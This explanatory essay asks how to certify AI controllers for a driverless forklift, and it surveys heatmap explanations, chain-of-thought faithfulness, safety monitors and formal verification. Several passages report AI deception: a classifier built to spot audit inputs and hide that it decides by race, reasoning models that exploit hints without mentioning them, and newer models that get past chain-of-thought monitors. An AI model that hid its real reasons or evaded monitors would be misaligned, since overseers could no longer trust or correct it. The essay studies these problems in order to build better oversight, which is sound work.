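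Newer methods search directly for the regions that most affect a detector's output. In *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2025), Ruoyu Chen and colleagues reported that their method was 23.7 per cent more faithful than earlier methods for one detector on a standard set of images. The method can also be applied to failed detections, which makes it more relevant to the crouching worker. Such a method tends to do well on covering tests because it searches for regions with large effects on the score, so an independent check, such as restaging the scene, is still necessary.

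A manufacturer could also deceive an assessor on purpose. Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues (2020) demonstrated how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They built a classifier for American criminal justice records that decided by race whenever it received a real record. LIME and SHAP test a model with artificially altered records. The classifier could usually recognise these and decided them by an irrelevant feature, so the explanations mostly named that feature rather than race.

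Image networks can also be retrained so that their heatmaps highlight the wrong parts of an image, with little loss of accuracy, as Heo, Joo and Moon showed in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019). A forklift maker could use the same technique to hide that its network relies on floor markings.

The attack on LIME and SHAP works because artificially altered inputs can be distinguished from real ones. An assessor can make the attack much harder by testing with real scenes, such as the same aisle with and without the floor marking, and by running her own explanation software on the approved weights. Fraud of this kind is probably rare among manufacturers that could lose a certificate. But the experiments also show that a network can rely on the wrong thing even when its heatmap looks good, so an honest manufacturer can't treat such a heatmap as evidence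 either.

### What attributions cannot establish

Better software might fix some of these problems, but others are mathematical. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024) studied methods with two common properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its baseline score, and each feature's attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of its attributions for the individual models. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

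Two hypothetical detectors that compute different functions can receive the same attribution. Both respond only to the brightness of a worker's vest, and both score 0.1 at the baseline brightness of 0 and 0.3 at the vest's brightness of 0.6. Because brightness is the only feature, integrated gradients and SHAP must both assign it the whole difference, +0.2, for each detector. But the first detector's score rises steadily with brightness, so a slightly brighter vest would raise it. The second detector's score climbs to 0.6 at brightness 0.4 and then falls, so a slightly brighter vest would lower it. The warehouse therefore can't use the attribution alone to decide whether to choose brighter or duller vests.

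The theorems extend this to the flexible models that people use in practice. Using such an attribution to infer how a model would respond to a change in a feature can be no better than guessing at random. This is a worst-case result, and a particular network may behave more simply, but an assessor cannot tell from the attribution alone whether it does.

Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest that once a user has stated her question precisely, she can often answer it by running the model many times on suitable inputs. To find out whether brighter vests help, the manufacturer can photograph crouching workers in vests of ten different brightnesses and plot the model's scores. This takes more work than computing a heatmap, and the result holds only for the conditions photographed, but it directly measures how vest brightness affects the scores.

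### Where explanations help

Explanations have proved most useful when developers treat them as hypotheses and test them by experiment. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen, Binder and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that recognised horses in photographs. Its heatmaps often highlighted a corner of the picture instead of the animal. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the training data had a photographer's tag there. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. The accuracy figures had not revealed the problem because the test photographs had the same tags.

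The forklift maker's network could similarly rely on the green floor of the test hall to detect crouching people. If heatmaps for crouching people keep highlighting the floor, the developers can recolor it in 100 images and check whether the scores fall. With the heatmaps, they don't have to test every feature of the hall, but the evidence for the file comes from the test on the recolored images.

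This depends on somebody noticing the clue. Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim (2022) trained networks that provably relied on misleading signals, then tested whether explanations would reveal those signals to a user who did not know what to look for. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* reports that attribution, concept-based and training-example methods were ineffective for this, especially when the signal was diffuse, like a blurred background. Attribution methods also raised false alarms about networks that did not use the signal. A match between a vest and the shelving behind it has no location of its own in the image, so a heatmap would probably not reveal it either.

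Studies with users give mixed results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, deliberately trained a poor classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Of 27 participants with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. But snow is a large feature that is easy to name, and the researchers had chosen an example in which the explanations would work.

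In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel, Cadène and Serre (2022) ran larger experiments with 1,150 people. Participants saw explanations of a classifier's answers, then predicted its answers to new images. Heatmaps helped them when the classifier had an obvious bias, but were not useful for a more typical classifier's failures, the kind an investigator faces.

Helping people to catch individual errors seems harder still. In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to accept or reject a classifier's answers. Heatmaps were no more effective than showing similar training images. On the difficult task of telling dog breeds apart, people who saw heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2022), a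 study with nearly 1,000 participants, found that explanations made people trust even incorrect predictions.

These participants judged photographs at leisure. A trained supervisor might do better with practice, but she would also have much less time. A forklift maker that wants to give her a heatmap should first measure whether supervisors stop more trucks in time with it than without it, and how often they stop one for no reason. EASA's concept paper points out that an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not make the user trust the system more. An explanation of the crouching worker's score, for example, should have made the supervisor reach for the button. A rise in trust is therefore a poor measure of success.

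## Relying on reasons that a controller gives in words

The forklift's detector outputs only a score, so engineers need a separate method to explain that score. Some newer controllers also give a reason in words, such as "Slow down because a person is crouching by the shelf". An investigator will find this much easier to read than a heatmap, but the stated reason may have had little effect on how the machine moved.

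### From images and instructions to motion

These controllers are called vision-language-action models. Developers take a language model that can also process images and train it to control a machine. The model splits the camera images and the written instruction into small pieces called tokens, converts each token into a list of numbers, and combines information from different tokens layer by layer. It then has to turn the result into a movement. AutoVLA, a research model for cars, does this by choosing from a fixed list of short movements, in the same way that an ordinary language model chooses the next word.

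Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA, has separate parts for language and motion. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the language part takes in the camera images, the car's recent movement and a prompt, then writes a short text linking a driving decision to its causes. The language part also keeps intermediate values for every image and text token. The motion part uses all of these values to turn random numbers into a path.

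To train the motion part, the developers mix a number from a real path, a, with random noise, ε:

z = (1 − t)ε + ta

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real path), and the motion part learns to output the difference a − ε. If the noise is 0.8 and the real value is 0.2, the halfway mix is 0.5 and the correct output is −0.6. On the road, the model has no real path to copy, so it starts from noise and adds its estimate of the difference in small steps. Two runs on the same images can therefore give different paths unless they use the same random numbers.

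*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which introduced the family, presents explicit reasoning as a way to make decisions interpretable, and NVIDIA trained the model to make its text and actions agree. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), at Uber, note in *VLADriveBench* that NVIDIA reported measurements of this agreement without publishing its method. Google DeepMind makes a similar claim for robots in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), which describes a model that alternates between written reasoning and movement. The company says this makes the robot's behaviour easier to interpret.

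No notified body appears to have certified such a model for a safety function. NVIDIA describes the released Alpamayo-R1 as a research model without automotive-grade validation. Google DeepMind leaves collision avoidance to separate systems on the robot. A forklift maker could similarly let a vision-language-action model choose the route and speed while the people detector triggers the brakes.

The text could still matter after an accident, because the planner's choice of speed affects how badly someone is hurt. Suppose a later version of the forklift has such a planner, and two seconds before hitting the crouching worker it wrote "Keep speed because the aisle is clear". (The planner and its text are invented.)

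### What the sentence could prove

In the simplest design, the language model writes an instruction, and a small program with no access to the camera converts it into a speed. The instruction "keep speed" then directly causes the motion, and an assessor can review the program like any other software. But the reason given after the instruction, "because the aisle is clear", may have had no influence on the choice. In Alpamayo, even the instruction is only one influence on the motion, because the part that produces the motion also reads the image values.

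Other designs produce the text and the path side by side from the same image features. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, warns that the path may not depend on the text at all in such designs. If the forklift had written "person by the shelf" and driven on, that would be good evidence that the shared features contained information about the worker and that the fault arose later. An auditor could learn much less from "The aisle is clear", since the part that computed the path could have had information that never reached the text.

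Someone could also ask the model after the accident why it kept its speed. Even if the model is given the recorded images again, its answer comes from a new computation with a different prompt. The answer may suggest something to test, such as the vest, but it does not prove anything about what happened in the original computation.

A model that answers questions about causes well may still not act on the causes it names. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about causes in traffic scenes, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. The best model got 70.6 per cent right, and four did worse than chance. Across the models, accuracy on these questions was not statistically related to how well they adjusted their paths to the changed scene.

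### Inserting a hint

The best-known test of written reasoning comes from research on language models that answer questions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If a model switches to B when it sees the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, so a complete account of the model's reasons should mention the hint.

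The researchers used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so detail does not indicate that an explanation is complete. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint. The models learned to exploit it, but in most of these settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

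Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the hint test on twelve newer or openly available models in 41,832 runs. The rate at which the models mentioned an influential hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. An assessor therefore can't apply a rate measured on one model to another. The measured rate also depends on the classification method, as three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

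*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to re-examine an answer and find good reasons for it, which the text then reports correctly. On this view, the test mainly measures how complete the stated reasoning is. Completeness still matters for the forklift, because an auditor who suspects that the network relies on a green floor is looking for the kind of influence the text might omit.

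### Changing the text and measuring the path

Researchers can edit a machine's reasoning text, keep the images the same and measure whether its path changes. Nguyen and colleagues did this in a driving simulator. As a control, they fed each model's own text back in unedited. The path stayed exactly the same in all 24 experiments, so the editing procedure itself had no effect.

The researchers then gave ORION, another research model for cars, a text from a moment when it had braked. This shortened the car's predicted path over the next three seconds in 81.9 per cent of the time steps, by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, and replacing the text with the word "depicts", repeated, nearly doubled the effect. ORION's text therefore influenced the motion, but not through its meaning.

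When the researchers compared text and motion without editing either, ORION had the best agreement of the three models they tested. Its text and motion matched because both responded to the same images, even though the meaning of one did not influence the other. An assessor who reads a hundred of ORION's texts alongside its videos could easily mistake the texts for explanations of its driving.

In Alpamayo 1.5, the meaning of the text did affect the car's path. When the road was empty, a text about a pedestrian shortened the path over the next two seconds by about 0.35 metres. A text telling the car to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. With a pedestrian near the kerb, the car always stopped when it used its own text, but it hit the pedestrian in all four trials when the researchers inserted a text saying that the road was clear. The same text had no effect when a stopped car blocked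 the lane. If a manufacturer makes the text a real cause of the motion so that it can serve as evidence, errors in the text can also cause accidents.

Alpamayo probably relied more on the text in the simulator than it would on a road, because the simulator's images differ from the real recordings NVIDIA used for training. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo on real recordings. They rewrote the decision in the text, for example from "left" to "right", and subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. The end of Alpamayo 1.5's path moved by 2.1 metres on average. They call the link between text and motion weak because the average change along the path was about a fifth of the change from blanking the cameras. But blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and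 a 2.1-metre shift would matter a great deal in a warehouse aisle.

The results for unedited texts are more worrying. In 155 scenes where Alpamayo 1.5's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side only 71 times, about as often as expected by chance. Bends in the road may explain some of the mismatches, since a car can move left within its lane while the lane curves right. But the effect of bends should largely cancel out over many scenes, and the median endpoints for "left" and "right" were only one centimetre apart. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, although the path depended more on whether there was any text than on most changes to the text's content.

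The text did respond to the images. When the researchers erased the object that a model had named as its reason, the new text no longer mentioned that object. A similar result for the forklift would support using the text as a clue to what the model detected, even if the text doesn't explain the motion.

### The position in late 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading language models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

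One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. When instructed to, recent models were also better than earlier ones at controlling what their reasoning text reveals and at getting past monitors.

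OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, links the trend to ordinary progress. Models that predict text better before any further training can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some changes in architecture increase this ability further. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers consider both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning text. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, reviews further evidence and wants every leading developer to publish how much its models can do without written reasoning.

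These results come from general-purpose language models, and Alpamayo 1.5, with 10 billion parameters, is probably far smaller than the largest of them. But manufacturers build their controllers on language models and will want to switch to better ones. A new version might drive better and write more fluently while the path it drives depends less on the reasons it writes. The usual driving tests would not reveal this, so the manufacturer should repeat the editing tests for every version.

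### When incomplete reasons are still useful

Many safety researchers still want to read this text. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that the method misses some misbehaviour, as does every other known way of overseeing AI. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning text did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer texts were usually easier to monitor. AISI still considers monitoring useful, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

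The argument is strongest when a task is so hard that the model has to write down intermediate steps to solve it, because someone who reads those steps sees part of the computation. The forklift's present detector already brakes for people without written steps, but planning the order of forty deliveries might require them. If so, the text about the deliveries could be better evidence than the sentence about the clear aisle, even if the same model wrote both.

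A worrying text also deserves more weight than a reassuring one. If the planner wrote "person ahead, keep speed", an investigator has a strong lead that she can test by replay, but "the aisle is clear" gives her little evidence.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) treat the text as a specification and check whether the path satisfies it. This use doesn't require the text to be the cause of the motion. They first removed 50 of 150 pairs of texts and paths by Alpamayo 1.5 because the texts were unreliable. In 43 of these, the text relied on something that the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane.

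Of the remaining 100 paths, 26 did not match their text. Seven of those 26 were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, though nine unsafe paths are too few for a precise estimate. The best automatic check compared the path with a map of the lanes and used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. It flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. A warehouse truck that stopped at every such alarm would stop too often to get much work done. The manufacturer could instead save a clip when a mismatch lasts for about a second.

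### Storing and labelling the text

Reasoning text takes up little space. If a truck's planner writes 200 bytes ten times a second, it produces about 14 GB in 250 eight-hour days. Nobody could check whether the text was right about the aisle if a company kept the text but deleted the images to save space.

The log should keep the controller's reasoning text word for word, separate from any summary shown to the supervisor. Young counted keywords and found acknowledgements of an influential hint in about 87.5 per cent of models' reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. A log that contains only the final answer could therefore lose the most useful part of the explanation.

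Each entry also needs a label showing what kind of evidence it is. The example below is invented.

| Log field | Entry | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | "Keep speed because the aisle is clear" | Generated by the model, cause not verified |
| Text complete, path issued | 14:03:07.20, 14:03:07.28 | Measured |
| Use of the text | Motion part reads text and images | Design information |
| Model version, prompt, random numbers | Planner 1.3, prompt 7, seed 48213 | Recorded settings |
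| Editing test for this version | Reversing the decision changed the speed in 31 of 100 scenes | Test result |
| Answers to later questions | None | Written after the event |

Timestamps show whether the planner's text existed before the path. The text must have come first to be a cause, but that doesn't prove it was one, so nobody should copy it into the "cause" field of an accident report. If somebody later asks the model for a reason, the company should store the answer as a new entry with the exact question, the date and the name of the person who asked.

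With these fields, an investigator can replay the decision using the logged text instead of letting the model write new text. If the same images, text and random numbers reproduce the path, she can change "the aisle is clear" to "a person is crouching by the shelf" and run it again. If the truck then slows down, the sentence could change this decision, and she can examine why the model wrote it. If the speed stays the same, the false sentence probably did not cause the truck to keep its speed, and she has to look for the cause in the images and the rest of the network.

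## Certifying a controller that cannot explain itself

An assessor who can't rely on heatmaps or written reasons still has to decide whether the truck may enter the warehouse. She can refuse any controller that nobody can explain, or look for other evidence that it is safe. Researchers have argued over this choice for years, mostly with courts and hospitals in mind.

### Whether an explanation is necessary

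Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that in such decisions even one false negative or false positive could be too many. The same applies to a forklift, but its two kinds of error are very unequal. A judge does serious harm by wrongly detaining or wrongly releasing someone, whereas a forklift that stops for a coat on a hook loses only a few seconds. Its maker can therefore accept many false alarms to avoid missing one person.

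Rudin's next premise is that an explanation added afterwards can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about a tenth of the decisions, and the user doesn't know which tenth. This applies to machinery as much as to courts, but it doesn't show that every incomplete explanation is false. The statement "Painting the floor grey hardly changes the score" leaves out nearly everything about the network and can still be exactly right.

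Her opponents mostly share her low opinion of such explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) think current methods are unlikely to deliver trust or transparency in decisions about individual patients (*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*). Babic and colleagues say these methods give users "ersatz understanding", according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

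The two sides disagree about the remedy. Rudin thinks a readable model is usually available with little or no loss of accuracy. In her work on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on the same data. Being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. But most of her evidence comes from tables of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or a cable's inspection record. A camera image isn't made up of such quantities, so her claim applies only partly to the forklift's detector.

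Several writers on medicine think that a preference for readable models can kill patients, for example if a readable model misses more tumours than an opaque one. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons, however, long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a plausible theory about how the disease recurred, and only clinical trials showed that the theory was false. These writers think developers should test a system on the exact task it will perform, compare it with the alternatives and rule out other uses. Ghassemi and colleagues also prefer rigorous validation to a requirement for explanations.

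*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the charge that preferring interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice" by pointing out that clinicians may prefer such a system to a more accurate black box, and that designers should take this into account. This argument doesn't help much with a driverless truck, which brakes without human input.

The medical argument depends on ignorance about causes, and its supporters accept that structural engineering is different because engineers can calculate what load a bridge will bear. The forklift presents both kinds of problem. An assessor has good reason to reject an unexplained braking distance, because physics determines how far the forklift rolls after the brakes come on. But requiring a theory of which patterns of brightness are a person would rule out every camera-based detector, since no such theory exists. Medicine also tolerates much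 higher error rates. A diagnostic test that misses one patient in ten may still be better than the doctor, while performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours.

Safety engineers tend to accept neither side completely. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) treats complex networks as black boxes but calls for qualitative arguments alongside test results, because those results are limited and open to interpretation. EASA asks for additional safety measures where engineers cannot fully understand a model. Even Ghassemi considers explanations useful for auditing and monitoring systems to catch their flaws (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *Trust and accuracy*).

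### A monitor with the last word

The manufacturer can move the part of the task that can be calculated from physics out of the network and into a safety monitor. The monitor uses its own sensor to measure the distance to whatever is ahead and calculates the highest speed from which the truck could still stop in time. The truck then drives at that speed or the speed the network's software commands, whichever is lower. Engineers call this run-time assurance, or a simplex architecture. If the monitor alone meets the required performance level, the assessor doesn't need an explanation of the network's outputs.

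The monitor's rule has to allow for a person walking towards the truck while it brakes:

S = vₚ(t + v/a) + vt + v²/(2a)

Here S is the required distance, vₚ the person's speed, v the truck's speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the limit that Kurzidem and colleagues assume for workers in a factory. The truck drives at 2.0 metres per second, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1.0 metre per second squared. (The truck's figures are illustrative.) It needs 2.0 seconds to brake to a standstill, so the person has 2.3 seconds to walk:

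1.6 × 2.3 + 2.0 × 0.3 + 2.0 = 3.68 + 0.60 + 2.00 = 6.28 metres

The manufacturer then adds margins for errors in the measured distance and for an outstretched arm. In the accident, the truck reacted faster and braked harder than this, but the monitor has to use the worst values the manufacturer can guarantee, such as those for a full load and worn tyres.

The monitor need not stop the truck every time something comes closer than 6.28 metres. It can also slow it down:

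| Truck speed | Required distance before margins |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 6.28 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 4.46 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 2.88 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.56 m |

The crouching worker was six metres ahead, 28 centimetres too close. A monitor with its own distance sensor would have slowed the truck at once, without having to recognise her as a person. Even at the assumed worst braking rate, the truck would have stopped in 2.6 metres.

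An auditor can check from the log whether the truck followed the rule. A distance of 6.35 metres at full speed is within the rule, but if the next entry shows 6.22 metres, the brakes must come on within 0.3 seconds. She needs only the distance, speed and brake response, and any violation is a fault regardless of what the network computed.

The argument fails if the monitor gets its distances from the network's list of detected people. With a score of 0.3, the worker is not on that list, so the monitor treats the aisle as empty and allows 2.0 metres per second. The truck breaks the worker's ankle, but when the auditor rechecks the rule against the logged distances, they find no violation.

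A second network may not help much either. Suppose two networks each miss 40 of 4,000 crouching people in a test set. If their errors were unrelated, they would both miss the same person less than once on average. But if the manufacturer trained both on the same images, they may both miss the same 12 people in matching vests.

The monitor needs its own sensor, processor, power supply and route to the brakes, and the network's computer must not be able to change the monitor's settings. Even a small share of common failures greatly raises the risk. Suppose each of two channels fails once in every 1,000 times the truck should stop. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a million times. If 5 per cent of the failures hit both channels at once, for instance because of a voltage drop, the truck fails to stop about once in 20,000 times. ISO 13849-1 includes a points system for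 measures against such common causes, and a design with redundant channels has to score at least 65 out of 100.

### What a monitor can miss

The calculation is only as reliable as its assumptions about the floor and the worker's speed. On a wet floor that halves the braking rate, the required distance rises from 6.28 to 11.48 metres. If the floor is dry but a worker runs at 3 metres per second, it rises to 9.5 metres. The manufacturer can ban running and wet floors in the instructions, but the assessor should ask what the truck does when somebody ignores those rules.

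The sensor also has gaps. A conventional safety scanner sweeps a flat plane near the floor, so it can detect feet but miss someone leaning out from a shelf above that plane. Newer sensors cover a volume. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* describes an ultrasonic sensor certified in June 2026 to safety integrity level 2 and performance level d. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* describes a camera from the German company SICK that measures distance by the travel time of light. Its performance level, c, would not be enough on its own for a stop that requires level d.

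No sensor on the truck can detect a person behind a pallet. If someone steps out one metre ahead, the rule takes effect too late unless the truck is moving very slowly, so the monitor also needs a speed limit for blind corners. Hard braking can also create a hazard by tipping the load.

The larger drawback is lost productivity. The monitor treats every object as a person who might start walking, so the truck has to approach each shelf very slowly. Manufacturers want learned detectors largely to avoid such restrictions. They may be tempted to have the monitor use the network's classifications, so that the truck can keep its speed near a pallet. A misclassification can then suppress a stop, which makes the network part of the safety function again. A network that can only add stops doesn't create this problem.

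In Kurzidem and colleagues' project, a network is meant to stop a robot arm for people but let it keep moving when a driverless vehicle passes. If the network mistakes a person for a vehicle, the arm doesn't stop, so the network needs the full set of safety evidence. The researchers assume that a separate safety function without AI stops the vehicles for people.

### Models that people can read

Rudin would ask whether the detector itself could be readable. An older kind of person detector came fairly close. It measures the direction of edges in each part of the image and adds them up with fixed weights, and an engineer can plot which edges count for or against a person. In *Pedestrian Detection* (2012), Dollár, Wojek, Schiele and Perona found that a well-known detector of this kind from 2005 had a miss rate of about 68 per cent on a standard set of street scenes. By 2016, Zhang, Lin, Liang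 and He had reached 9.6 per cent with learned features in *Is Faster R-CNN Doing Well for Pedestrian Detection?*

It is unfair to blame readability for all of that large gap, because eleven years of work separate the two methods. Rudin objects to judging readable models by comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. A fairer test is to make an existing network more readable and measure what is lost.

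Rudin describes one such design, a bird-recognition network that learns typical parts from its training pictures, such as the head of a particular sparrow. It classifies a new picture by how closely the picture's parts resemble the stored ones, so the similarities it displays are the ones it used. Rudin calls these networks approximately as accurate as the networks they are adapted from. Chen, Li and colleagues, who introduced the design in *This Looks Like That* (2019), measured an accuracy loss of at most 3.5 percentage points.

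In the forklift, such a network might show that the crouching worker resembled a stored crate more than any stored person. That would give the investigator a good lead, but another network, which nobody can interpret, still computes the resemblance. Hoffmann, Fanconi, Rade and Kohler showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that the network's similarity ratings can differ from people's, and that image compression can affect its output. A loss of 3.5 points on birds is also no guide to the loss on people half hidden by pallets.

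Readable models do better in control, once another component has turned the image into a few meaningful numbers. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained neural networks to play versions of the video game Pong and to balance a pole on a cart. They then trained decision trees to imitate the networks. The trees performed as well as the networks, and the researchers could prove, for example, that one of them never lost a simple version of the game. But the trees received the positions of the ball and paddle as numbers and didn't have to find them in a picture. A forklift maker has little reason to use an unreadable model to choose a speed from a known distance.

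Rudin also proposes two rules for regulators. One would ban black boxes from certain important decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require the maker of a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. A notified body could already ask for this report, which would show whether the manufacturer had tried such methods. For a truck, the interpretable alternatives should include a laser scanner and a lower speed.

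### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a defined set. Such a proof can cover more variations of an image than anyone could test one by one.

Most of the leading tools calculate bounds layer by layer. Suppose a toy network has one input x, between 0.4 and 0.6, and its score is max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.2). An engineer wants to prove that the score is always at least 0.1. The first part lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.2 and 0.4, so the calculated lower bound is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The true score is always 0.2, but the proof fails because the calculation combines the lowest value of the first part with the highest value of the second, which never occur together.

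The tool then splits the range. For x between 0.4 and 0.5, the lowest conceivable score is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and for x between 0.5 and 0.6 it is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Both halves meet the requirement, which completes the proof. Real tools use tighter bounds but still have to split hard problems, and thirty rounds of halving every piece would produce about a billion pieces.

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, so the forklift's ten million weights are well within that range. The largest network was the same in the previous year's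 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

The number of weights is a poor measure of what the tools can do, because most of the properties for image networks concern tiny changes to one picture. In one set of problems, a camera in a room moves by a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas the forklift travels about 13,000 times as far between two images.

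The competition also includes a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector. The property to be verified is that at least one bounding box still identifies the same object with enough confidence, however the image changes within set limits. This is close to what a forklift needs, but the images are 52 by 52 pixels, and the forklift's network takes in about 150 times as many numbers.

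Training a network so that proofs succeed can reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network classified 83.5 per cent of the photographs correctly. For 66.0 per cent, a tool could prove that no change of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 in any pixel would alter the network's correct answer. When the developers trained the same design to withstand 8 steps, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. A wider network trained to withstand 2 steps was more accurate, at 85.4 per cent, but harder to verify: the proofs covered only 60.3 per cent of the photographs, and in 14 per cent of cases the tool had no answer after 1,000 seconds.

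Even complete success would leave the main requirement unproved. To verify that the network detects every person, an engineer has to define mathematically the set of all images that contain a person. Kurzidem and colleagues ask "what defines a human?", and nobody has a formal answer. A manufacturer can prove that small changes won't hide any of 4,000 photographed people, but the proof doesn't cover anyone else who walks in. For the crouching worker, a tool might well prove that the score stays below 0.5 under every small change, which would mean the network's wrong answer is stable.

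One way around this is to use another network to define the images. In a set of competition problems, a generator produces a road scene from five numbers, including the distance to the vehicle ahead. The tools then try to prove that a second network estimates that distance correctly for every image the generator can produce within a small range of those numbers. For the forklift, the numbers could describe posture and lighting. But a generator whose training images included no vest matching the shelving may be unable to produce one, in which case the proof doesn't cover it.

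Verification is much more useful when the inputs are physical quantities. The best-known example is a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can write down what the advice should be in a given situation. A forklift maker could similarly try to prove that, at full speed, a learned speed controller always brakes when the distance is below 6.28 metres. Some tools can also analyse a controller together with a model of the machine it steers. The result still depends on a correct distance measurement.

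Verification tools make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, which two researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had no recorded errors. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, and an assessor would be wise to ask for one too. She should also ask which version of the network the proof covers, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while the truck runs a compiled network with 8-bit weights.

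### Counting failures

Testing doesn't require a definition of a person, only people whom the truck should detect. Suppose the network misses a fraction p of them. The chance that it detects n people in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below p after a test without a single miss, the tester needs this chance to be at most 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

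A claim of fewer than one miss in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 independent trials without a miss. The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. To show fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, the upper limit of performance level d, the manufacturer needs about 3 million hours without such a failure. The fleet of 100 trucks, each running 5,000 hours a year, would take six years to accumulate those hours. A single failure during that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

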